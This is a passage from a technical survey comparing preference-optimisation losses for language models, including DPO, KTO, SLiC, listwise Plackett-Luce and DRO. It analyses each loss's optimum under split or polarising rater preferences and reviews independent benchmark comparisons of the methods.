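Plackett-Luce fails when some of the options are nearly identical. If readers are evenly split between summary A of the beach post, which makes a joke, and summary B, which is plain, the two have equal scores. Now add B′, which differs from B by one comma. Readers who like the joke still choose A, while the others divide evenly between B and B′, so the first choices are 50%, 25% and 25%. With equal scores, Plackett-Luce predicts a third each. To fit the new choices, A's score would have to exceed B's by log 2, or 0.69, but the model would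 then predict that 67% of readers prefer A when they see only A and B. In fact 50% do, so no scores fit both situations.

This matters for listwise methods because samples from one model are often close variants of one another. In such a list, a response unlike the others can get too high a score because the raters who prefer it don't split their choices among similar responses.

Polarising responses also cause problems. Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that Plackett-Luce has the same form as the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians use to analyse survival times. Applied to ratings, the model assumes that one of two responses does better across the whole scale. Suppose half of all readers give one response 5 out of 5 and half give it 1, while everyone gives another response 3. The first response is more likely to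 get a very high rating but also more likely to get a very low one, which violates the assumption. Nagpal warns that the model will probably misjudge preferences on polarising topics, but offers no experiments. With only two responses, the model's scores can be set to fit any win rate, so the misfit appears only when the same scores have to explain several comparisons.

### How thumbs lead back to Bradley-Terry

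Binary feedback seems to avoid all this, since nobody compares anything. But the model can return when someone builds pairs out of thumbs. Suppose people give response y a thumbs-up with probability σ(s(y) − t(x)), where s is the quality of the response and t is how demanding people are on prompt x. Suppose too that the labels on A and B, two responses to the same prompt, are independent. The chances of the two ways in which the labels can differ are

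$$P(A\text{ up},\,B\text{ down})=\sigma(s_A-t)\,\sigma(t-s_B)$$

$$P(A\text{ down},\,B\text{ up})=\sigma(t-s_A)\,\sigma(s_B-t)$$

For any z, σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z. Dividing the first line by the second therefore gives

$$e^{\,s_A-t}\cdot e^{\,t-s_B}=e^{\,s_A-s_B}$$

When responses A and B get different labels, A is the approved one with probability σ(s_A − s_B), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The threshold t cancels, much as the partition function does in DPO.

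If A scores 1, B scores 0, and the threshold is 0.5, people approve of A 62% of the time and B 38% of the time. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers these rates to 12% and 5%. At both thresholds, A is the approved response in 73% of the pairs whose labels differ. Stricter raters produce fewer such pairs, 16% of all pairs instead of 53%.

The formula for the approval rate hardly restricts it, because on a given prompt any rate strictly between 0 and 1 equals σ of some number. The assumption that matters is that the labels are independent. If they are, the resulting pairs follow Bradley-Terry however people form their opinions, and each response's score is the log-odds of its approval rate.

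These pairs also can't reveal a cycle, even if the same people rate every response and the labels are therefore not independent. The number of people who approve only of A minus the number who approve only of B equals A's total approvals minus B's. The majority in each pair therefore favors the response with more total approvals, and ranking responses by their totals can't produce a cycle. The three readers whose preferences form a cycle still disagree as before, but their thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels don't show it.

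DPO can therefore fit such pairs well, but the reward it recovers is the log-odds of approval, which may not be what anyone wants to maximise. On that scale, raising approval from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. BCO's classifier uses the same scale without building pairs, but it makes a stronger assumption than the derivation above because it uses a single threshold for all prompts instead of letting t vary by prompt.

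### KTO and contradictory annotators

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to show an advantage of KTO over DPO when annotators contradict one another. A prompt has two possible responses, a and b. A majority p of the annotators prefer a, and the rest prefer b. DPO's loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is log(p/(1−p)), which means that

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

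If the reference policy favours b strongly enough, the optimal policy still produces b more often than a, even though most people prefer a. For example, suppose 60% prefer a, β is 1, and the reference probabilities are 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b. The optimal policy's ratio of a to b is then (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.64, so it chooses a only 39% of the time. KTO's update, by contrast, always makes a more likely relative to b if good and bad examples have equal weights.

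The theorem compares DPO's endpoint with the direction in which KTO moves. DPO moves in the same direction, raising a from 30% to 39%, but stops there because the gap in implicit reward has reached its target, whereas KTO's push towards a weakens but never reverses. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favouring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

The condition about weights also matters, because if bad examples count twice as much as good ones, KTO pushes both responses down at the start of training. When the reference probability of a is 0.1, this makes a less likely relative to b, so KTO moves the model away from the majority's choice.

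DPO's result comes from the KL penalty, not from Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry can fit any split of opinion between two responses with some score gap, so it can't be wrong here. RLHF with a perfect reward model would also choose response a 39% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) makes the general point that the KL penalty passes on the reference policy's bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

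At β = 0.1, a common setting, the first factor in the formula for DPO's optimum becomes 1.5¹⁰, so the reference policy would have to favour b by more than about 58 to 1. Whole responses often differ by that much, which is only about 4 in log-probability. But this is often harmless, because any particular long answer is less probable than most short ones, and a policy can favour good long answers as a group while giving each one a tiny probability.

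The same factor can also exaggerate a majority. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, if 60% of people prefer *a*, the optimal policy chooses *a* 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". They replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the optimal policy chooses *a* and *b* in the same 60-to-40 proportion as people do.

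### When people want different things

A 60-to-40 split between two responses can come from one population that finds the choice difficult or from two groups with firm and opposite views. Bradley-Terry assigns the same reward gap in both cases. Shirali and colleagues study the second case by dividing users into types that each follow Bradley-Terry with their own reward function. They prove that a mixture of such types may not follow Bradley-Terry. They also prove that if the goal is to find the response with the highest average reward across users, no method can reliably do so from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

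In one of their examples, everyone gives the first response a reward of 0.5. Nine users in ten give the second response 1, but the tenth finds it offensive and gives it −10. The second response has the lower average, −0.1 against 0.5, yet it wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO ranks it higher. A comparison records which response a person prefers but almost nothing about how strongly, so the offended users count for no more than 10% of the votes.

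Adding a third response can also reverse DPO's ranking of the first two. In another example, half the users give responses A and B rewards of 6 and 1, and the other half give them 3 and 9. B has the higher average, and DPO ranks it first. Suppose a third response, C, gets a reward of 2 from everyone, which makes it nobody's favourite. A beats C far more reliably than B does, because half the users slightly prefer C to B. The Borda counts become 0.62 for A and 0.55 for B, so DPO now ranks A above B.

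Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to see how often this could happen with real opinions. Changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions, and the top answer on 136 of them. These were survey answers rather than language model responses, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

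Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the results can get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it learns, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a parameter κ controls how reliably people choose the response they value more. (Their paper writes β for κ.) If each person contributes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

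$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

In the proof, a small minority loves one response and cares about nothing else, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. The groups' sizes are chosen so that every pair splits evenly, which means no method can identify from the comparisons which response would do the most good.

NLHF reaches this limit. If people choose their favourite over their least favourite 99% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34, so NLHF gets at least 43% of the best possible average utility. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a worse guarantee. Without a KL constraint, their distortion grows at least in proportion to κ, at about twice NLHF's rate. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially.

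The exponential case relies on a response that is very common in the comparisons but very rare under the reference policy. The reward model fits that response well, which makes it less accurate on the responses that the policy can choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF performs this badly when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

Shirali and colleagues show that if one user of each type labels every pair, DPO can recover the best policy by training only on the pairs where they all agree, with β multiplied by the number of types. This works because the odds that everyone prefers A, rather than everyone preferring B, are the product of the individual odds, and multiplying odds adds up the differences in reward. The method discards a lot of data, but they prove that with more than three types, no direct loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still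 converge to the best policy.

They tested this loss by training Llama-3-8B on Anthropic-HH, with labels from three simulated types of annotator, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. DPO on ordinary labels agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the version that used unanimous labels agreed on 71.7%.

### Do binary labels escape the problem?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels would rank responses correctly by approval rate, even if nobody knew who gave which label, if the probability of approval rose linearly with how much a person valued a response. Gölz and colleagues point out that when the probability of an observable event is a linear function of each person's utility, the event's overall frequency reveals the average utility. They discuss votes, but the argument applies equally to thumbs.

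Logistic approval doesn't have this property because a logistic curve isn't a straight line. The table shows the example with the offended minority again, assuming that each person approves with probability σ(reward − t).

| Raters' threshold t | Approve of the first response | Approve of the second, which offends 10% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 82% | 79% |
| 0 | 62% | 66% |
| 1 (strict) | 38% | 45% |

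Lenient raters rank the two responses correctly, because most people approve of both and the order depends on the minority's objections. With a higher threshold for approval, the offensive response ranks higher, as it does in comparisons. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry information about absolute quality that comparisons lack, and Nagpal also suggests using feedback on single responses to recover it. Whether this feedback corrects the ranking depends on how people decide when to approve.

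Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels have a clearer advantage when the set of alternatives changes. If people judge each response on its own, its approval rate doesn't depend on the other responses in the dataset, so adding a third response can't reverse the order of the first two. Most tests of KTO lose this advantage because they split preference pairs into binary labels. A response's share of good labels is then its win rate against the responses it was paired with, which is the Borda count again.

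## What policy each method converges to

Two methods can produce different policies from the same ratings, even if both train perfectly. A loss's population optimum is the policy that minimises it given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. For the KL-regularised objective, this is π\*, the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β). Some of the other losses have an optimum of the same form, though often for a different reward, and the rest have optima of a different form.

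Published papers state the optima of DPO, DRO and DDRO. The papers that introduced SLiC-HF, KTO and BCO don't derive theirs, so the results below for those three are derived from their loss functions.

### DPO and its listwise version

If a share p of people prefer response A to response B, DPO's loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by log(p/(1−p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log-odds equal the difference between the true rewards. When the implicit rewards match every such difference, the policy is π\*, because its probabilities must sum to one.

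People don't have to compare every pair of responses. If they compare A with B and B with C, those two gaps determine the gap between A and C. But a response that is never compared with another can end up with any probability, because the loss doesn't constrain it.

The same reasoning extends to longer lists. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) considers lists of responses drawn from the reference policy, from which people pick the best according to the Plackett-Luce model. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest only when the learned reward equals the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, on every response the reference policy can produce. A full ranking includes that first choice, so listwise DPO also converges to π\* if people do rank by repeated choice.

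LiPO-λ's optimum has no known closed form, because its loss is not the likelihood of any choice model and the weight on each pair depends on how the policy currently ranks the responses. But if a judge gives each response a fixed quality label, the better response in each pair is always preferred, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows. Among the responses in the data, the policy then moves towards giving the best one all the probability. The sizes of the quality differences affect the path of training but not this endpoint.

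### SLiC stops at its margin

SLiC's hinge depends on g, the log-probability of A minus that of B. Its expected loss is

$$p\,\max(0,\,\delta-g)+(1-p)\,\max(0,\,\delta+g)$$

Between −δ and δ, this loss is a straight line with slope 1 − 2p, which is negative if the majority prefers A. Beyond δ the slope is 1 − p, which is positive unless everyone prefers A. The minimum is therefore at g = δ. A 51% majority and a 99% majority produce the same policy, and with δ = 1 the model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B in both cases. If everyone prefers A, however, any gap of at least δ has zero loss.

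The reference policy does not affect this result. In the normalised version, however, the gap in log-ratios converges to 1/β, so the final probabilities also depend on the reference policy.

SLiC-HF's cross-entropy term doesn't necessarily move the optimum, because the loss has a sharp corner at the margin. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, six people in seven prefer A, and δ is 1. The optimum then stays exactly at the margin for any λ up to 0.53 if the target text is A, or up to 0.98 if it is B. This fits a result from Zhao and colleagues' summarisation experiments, where the win rate was 86.2% with the original SFT targets as the target text and 85.5% with the model's own best-ranked samples.

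A loss can thus rank the responses correctly while discarding how large a majority preferred one to another. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of losses, called classification-calibrated, produce rewards that rank responses correctly. Standard members of this class include the hinge loss and the sigmoid loss, which has the same shape as KTO's.

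### KTO follows the majority, and cross-entropy recovers the odds

If a share q of raters approve of a response and good and bad labels have equal weight, KTO's expected loss on it is

$$q\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)+(1-q)\,\sigma(u)\;=\;q+(1-2q)\,\sigma(u)$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues derive an expression of this form while proving their theorem about contradictory annotators. It is linear in σ(u), so with the reference point z₀ held fixed, raising u always lowers the loss if more than half of the raters approve, and lowering u does so if fewer than half approve. The only limit on u is that the response probabilities must sum to one.

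BCO instead uses a cross-entropy loss, whose expected value, −q log σ(u) − (1−q) log σ(−u), is lowest when σ(u) = q. The optimal u is therefore the log-odds of approval, log(q/(1−q)), so approval rates of 51% and 99% give very different values. If each prompt could have its own shift, the optimal policy would be the KL-regularised optimum for a reward equal to these log-odds. The shift would have to equal −β log Z(x), the same prompt-dependent term that DPO cancels.

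KTO's optimum doesn't depend on the size of the majority, which makes it robust to random mistakes. If raters press the wrong button a fraction ε of the time, with ε below one half, the factor 1 − 2q becomes (1 − 2ε)(1 − 2q). Every response's factor shrinks by the same proportion, so the optimum doesn't move. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* shows the corresponding property for pairwise losses where, as in KTO, the losses at u and −u add up to a constant. Under cross-entropy, the same mistakes pull the log-odds towards zero.

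### One example through every method

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Raters see each equally often, the reference policy generates each half the time, and β is 1. SLiC has a margin of 1 and no cross-entropy term. DPO and SLiC train on the pairs in which one response got a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down. For DDRO, t is the average approval rate on the prompt. The table shows how often each method's optimal policy generates A, for three sets of approval rates. These are calculations from the losses, not experimental results.

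| Method | A 80%, B 40% | A 80%, B 60% | A 40%, B 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Cross-entropy, own shift for each prompt | 85.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Cross-entropy, no shift | 75.0% | 60.9% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 100% | about 80% | 100% |
| SLiC | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| DRO | 59.9% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| DDRO | 66.7% | 57.1% | 66.7% |

If A has an approval rate of 80% and B has one of 40%, A gets a thumbs-up and B a thumbs-down in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. A therefore wins six out of seven pairs where the ratings differ. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, DPO converges to a policy that picks A six times out of seven. Cross-entropy with a free shift converges to the same policy because the odds of approval are 4 for A and 2/3 for B, which is also a ratio of six.

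DRO's figures are much lower because its reward is the approval rate itself. A's approval rate is 0.4 higher than B's, so A ends up only e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely as B. DDRO multiplies each response's reference probability by its approval rate, so A ends up twice as likely as B. All three methods reach a KL-regularised optimum here, and their figures differ because their rewards do: the log-odds of approval for DPO, the approval rate for DRO, and the logarithm of the approval rate for DDRO. Higuchi and Suzuki also allow an extra KL penalty in DDRO's objective, which would pull its figures back towards 50%.

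Part of the difference between DPO and DRO is scale. With β lowered to 0.22, DRO would reach 85.7% in the first column and 71.0% in the other two, close to DPO. The two rewards still differ when approval rates are near 0% or 100%. For approval rates of 99% and 98%, DPO's policy would produce the better response 67% of the time, and DRO's, with the lower β, would do so 51% of the time.

The last two columns could describe the same responses judged by lenient and strict raters. If approval is a logistic function of quality minus a threshold, raising the threshold by about 1.8 turns approval rates of 80% and 60% into 40% and 20%. DPO converges to the same policy in both cases because the threshold cancels. KTO's policy changes because its optimum depends on which responses more than half of the raters like. When most raters like both responses, raising A's probability means lowering B's, and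 the two effects balance when A's probability is about 80%. When most raters dislike both, KTO lowers B's probability until A has all of it.

That last result depends on the even reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes A only 10% of the time, while raters still see both responses equally often and approve of A 40% of the time and B 20%. KTO then pushes both responses down, which favours the more probable one, as happens when bad examples have extra weight. Training ends with all the probability on B, the worse response. DPO would raise A from 10% to 23%. If raters saw the responses as often as the reference policy writes them, KTO would move towards A.

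KTO's 100% figures also differ from anything the KL-regularised objective produces. As *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) explains, that objective's optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference policy can produce, whereas the best policy without a KL penalty usually puts all its probability on a single response. KTO has a reference policy in its loss but can still converge to a single response.

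Lowering β doesn't have its usual effect on KTO either. With approval rates of 80% for A and 60% for B, and β = 0.1, DPO's policy produces A more than 99.9% of the time and DRO's does so 88% of the time. KTO's figure falls slightly, to 75%. A small β makes KTO's curve almost straight over the range of log-ratios in this example, so the policy divides its probability in proportion to good labels minus bad ones. That difference is 60% for A and 20% for B, a ratio of three to one.

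With only good examples and a nearly straight curve, every response gets almost the same weight, so KTO turns into supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on good examples alone, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 removed its small lead over SFT and brought its average to 29.6, almost exactly SFT's score, which is consistent with this explanation. They instead attribute the drop to a smaller β tying the policy less closely to the reference model.

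### One reference point for many prompts

KTO estimates one reference point for the whole batch, although the log Z(x) term it stands in for differs from prompt to prompt. Richemond and colleagues criticise this, saying that KTO assumes the partition function is the same for every prompt in a batch and that its simplifying assumptions bias it towards suboptimal policies. In an appendix, they argue that a method without a second response to cancel log Z(x) has to learn it.

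For DRO, the best single constant recovers the optimal policy if the correct value is the same for every prompt.

The table shows that, to reach DPO's answer, the cross-entropy loss needs a shift of −1.01 when the approval rates are 80% and 60%, but +0.78 when they are 40% and 20%. No single shift works for a dataset that contains both kinds of prompt. With no shift, the policy changes too little when people like both responses and too much when they dislike both. When both responses are popular, the loss favors positive log-ratios for both, but their probabilities can't both rise. BCO's shift is an average over the whole dataset, so it can correct an overall bias but not these differences between prompts.

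For KTO, the criticism is only partly right. An exact reference point for each prompt still wouldn't lead KTO to π\*, because its loss doesn't recover the log-odds in the first place. With approval rates of 80% and 40%, the policy ends at 100% whatever the reference point is. But the reference point does matter when people like both responses:

| Reference point z₀, approval rates 80% and 60% | How often KTO's policy writes A |
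|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% |
| 0.19, the policy's actual KL divergence | 79.6% |
| 0.69 | 90.2% |
| 1.0 or more | 100% |

When the reference point is high, σ(u) is nearly proportional to a response's probability for both responses. The loss is then nearly linear in the probabilities, so the policy that minimizes it puts all its probability on the more popular response. Because the reference point is estimated from the whole batch, the policy for one prompt can depend on which other prompts are in the batch.

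DDRO makes a similar assumption by using one approval rate t for all prompts. Suppose the approval rates are 80% for A and 60% for the other response on half of the prompts, and 40% and 20% on the other half, so t is 0.5. The unmodified DDRO loss then leads the policy to write A 60% of the time on both kinds of prompt, instead of 57.1% on the first and 66.7% on the second.

### Does the level of the reward matter?

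Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the Bradley-Terry preferences or the optimal policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that it can still change how much people value the responses, if value is a logistic function of the reward minus a fixed reference point.

Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B has 0, the reference point is 0 and β is 1. Their values are 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.95. People now value both responses highly and almost equally, but they still choose A over B 73% of the time. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how much people value a response.

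The theorem is correct but implies little about the policy that KTO learns. It assumes that the reference point stays fixed as rewards rise. People's expectations may rise with the rewards, in which case the values don't change. KTO's loss also uses log-ratios instead of the true reward, and these are identical for the two reward functions at their shared optimum. The theorem is a better argument for collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels than for using the KTO loss.

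### Why trained models end up elsewhere

With limited data, finding the better response is much easier than learning the right probabilities. If training has only ten pairs with differing labels for the prompt with approval rates of 80% and 40%, response A loses the majority of them in about one in a thousand samples. SLiC depends only on the majority, so it will almost always reach its optimum. DPO reproduces the observed proportion of wins for A, which has a standard error of 11 percentage points. In 21% of samples, A wins all ten pairs, and DPO's optimum on those data is a policy that always writes A.

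Kang proves a general version of this. According to earlier work, when RLHF is trained on n comparisons between the reference policy's responses, the gap from the KL-regularised optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Kang instead measures the reward lost by always choosing the response that the learned reward ranks first, and proves that this loss shrinks exponentially with n. The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats the others by at least a fixed margin, which is doubtful for text, where small changes in wording produce near-ties. The result also concerns choosing the top response, while a chatbot usually samples from its policy.

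For the many pairs that have only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. In practice, the gap stays finite because the gradient shrinks and training stops early. If each step moves the gap in proportion to DPO's weight, reaching a gap of 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5. How far the policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, as well as β. A model also shares its parameters across prompts, so disagreements on similar prompts can partly substitute for repeated votes on the same prompt.

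Sharing parameters can also cause errors, because no real model can represent every distribution. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as predicting preferences from differences in log-ratios. The central question is then how closely a model's log-ratio differences can approximate the true preference log-odds.

A poor approximation can even make the policy worse. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter, θ. The probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely. When some pairs were more common in the data than others, DPO converged to probabilities of 47%, 21% and 32%, which put the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average reward below its starting level,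 to 0.895. When all three pairs were equally common, DPO converged to 21%, 48% and 31%, and the average reward rose to 1.17. With a fully flexible policy and true Bradley-Terry preferences, the number of comparisons per pair would not have affected the population optimum. IPO failed in the same way as DPO on the unbalanced data, while the paper's own method, AuxDPO, kept the correct order.

The last problem is that some responses are missing from the data. Coverage conditions describe how well the data cover the possible responses. The strictest version, which *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) calls global coverage, requires that no policy make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does, so every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/C. Even for ten-token responses from Llama 3, C would have to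 be at least 10⁵¹, and a guarantee that weakens as C grows would be useless.

A weaker condition, local coverage, applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. This suits RLHF better, because RLHF penalises that divergence. But the condition is still hard to meet for text, because a policy with a KL divergence of 10 can assign almost 9% probability to a response whose reference probability is 10⁻⁵¹.

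Kang shows that if all rewards lie between −B and B, the KL-regularised optimum changes no response's probability by more than a factor of e^(2B/β) from its value under the reference model. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 500 million, which is large but doesn't grow with response length.

This limit applies to the optimum, not to every policy with a low DPO or SLiC loss. RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to unfamiliar responses if the policy drifts towards them. Offline losses can keep falling while probability moves to text that nobody has rated, which may explain the increasingly long summaries from SLiC-HF's direct variant.

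## How the methods compare in independent tests

In theory, DPO, KTO and SLiC converge to quite different policies. In independent tests on the same preference pairs, DPO often outperforms the other two by a modest margin, but the ranking changes with the task, the model and the settings. Most of this evidence comes from baseline tables in papers where researchers introduce a newer method. These researchers hope their own method wins, but they have little reason to favour one older method over another.

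### DPO, KTO and SLiC on the same pairs

Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare a new loss with ten older ones in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, starting from either a base model after SFT or the developer's instruction-tuned version. They report tuning every baseline within its recommended range. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO drops the reference policy, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and requires a fixed margin between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

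| Loss | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama, base | Llama, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SLiC | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

DPO beat KTO by 2 to 7 points and SLiC by 3 to 13. SLiC hardly improved the instruction-tuned Llama. These rows appear to repeat figures from the 2024 paper that introduced SimPO. If so, SimPO's own developers measured its lead, and papers that reprint the numbers add no new evidence about the other methods.

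DPO, the hinge loss and KTO performed almost equally on school mathematics. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K problems. The model solved 49.8% of the test problems after training with DPO, 49.9% with the hinge loss and 50.5% with KTO.

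No variant scored significantly higher than DPO after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, scored 4.1 points above DPO, and even that difference was not significant, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage of two or three points.

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that a different method was clearly best on each of two tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries, and GPT-5-nano preferred the DPO model's output to human-written summaries in 89.9% of comparisons and the KTO model's in 81.1%.

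The order reversed on safety. They trained OLMo-3-7B on cybercrime prompts, without SFT, and tested it on prompts about violence and physical harm. A moderation tool passed 76.5% of the KTO model's responses and 58.1% of the DPO model's. This fits the finding by KTO's inventors that KTO works better than DPO when there is no SFT stage. However, the score counts every response the tool doesn't flag, including unhelpful ones.

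Listwise losses have had much less independent testing. The f-RPO study comes closest to an independent test. In it, Plackett-Luce served as a baseline and barely improved on DPO with the same rankings.

### Settings matter as much as losses

DPO's settings can change the outcome by more than its average advantage over SFT. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3 with many combinations of learning rate and β, then compared the models using Elo ratings. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were about 295 points apart, a gap at which the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over SFT was 176 points, and the worst combinations ended up below the SFT model.

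Settings that worked well for one model or dataset also often failed on another. Of the nine combinations of settings tested on every model, the best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model, by average benchmark score. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination for one preference dataset was the worst for UltraFeedback. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these reversals may be noise, but the reversals make it hard to trust a comparison that tunes the settings for one loss and reuses them for the others.

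Many comparisons do not tune each method separately. Li, for example, used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method. For SimPO, Li set β to 0.1 and the margin to 0.5. To reach that margin, the average log-probability per token had to differ by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the preferred response's tokens had to be about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's, on a geometric average. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) searches values of β between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, which would reduce the required difference to about 0.2 with the same margin. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO was the only variant in Li's comparison that did significantly worse than DPO, and Li's low β may be why.

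Afanasyev and Iov also used one learning rate for all their losses, and SimPO again did badly. Gemma3-4B scored 0.7 on Arena-Hard after SimPO training, down from 7.6 for the SFT model it started from. A drop this large probably means that SimPO was run with the wrong settings.

Tuning each method separately is fairer, but the methods are rarely tuned equally. The search ranges in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* contain three settings for DPO, three for KTO, 12 for SimPO and 16 for SLiC, with KTO's two class weights fixed at 1. A method tried with more settings has more chances to score well by luck.

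Tuning each method properly could take less compute if short runs were used to eliminate most bad settings for each loss. Mahadik and colleagues found that the order of the settings after about 30% of training had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final order. Validation loss was a poor guide, and at the smallest model size, choosing by it gave the worst setting for chat.

### Baselines that differ from the original method

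*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO, IPO and KTO on three small models and three datasets. DPO ranked held-out pairs more accurately than KTO in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. But the paper uses the wrong formula for KTO. It takes the reference point from the average log-ratio of the good responses in the batch, whereas the original uses mismatched prompts and responses. The paper's reference point therefore rises whenever the good responses become more likely, which cancels part of the improvement the loss is meant to reward.

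Each run also had only 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. Several trained models ranked fewer than half of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly, so these results are weak evidence of how KTO performs in normal use.

DDRO had a similar problem in Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. On Mistral-7B, DDRO averaged 16.5 over six benchmarks and DPO averaged 24.3, while the other five losses all averaged about 36. The paper's gradient formula for DDRO omits the function that DDRO's inventors added to suppress spikes in training, which could explain DDRO's low average.

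DPO's result is harder to explain. Its scores on three of the benchmarks matched DDRO's to the second decimal place, including 22.7% on a science quiz where guessing gets about 25%. Yet the model solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, as many as the models that worked normally. This looks more like a fault in a training run or an evaluation than a property of the DPO loss.

### What the scores measure

Length correction can change which method appears better. Liao and colleagues report raw win rates of 13.7% for SLiC and 12.4% for KTO with the Llama base model. After correction for length, KTO leads 14.2% to 12.3%. The methods differ little on MT-Bench, where SLiC, IPO, KTO, DPO and SimPO score within 0.4 points of one another on a ten-point scale in each of the four settings.

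Answer format can have the same effect in mathematics. Li trained models of several sizes and counted only GSM8K answers in the expected format. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, is an online method.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
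| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

SimPO went from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first at 7 billion, while SFT fell from second place to last. But under a more flexible rule for extracting the answer, the 7-billion-parameter SFT model gains 3.9 points, to about 80.3%, and the SimPO model loses 4.9, to about 80.9%. Nearly all of SimPO's lead over SFT therefore came from how the models wrote their answers.

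The best training settings also depend on the benchmark. Mahadik and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did best on chat benchmarks with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, but did best on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning with a rate five times as high. The choice of judge mattered less. Two judge models ranked the settings in nearly the same order at every model size except the smallest.

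### Where the model and the labels come from

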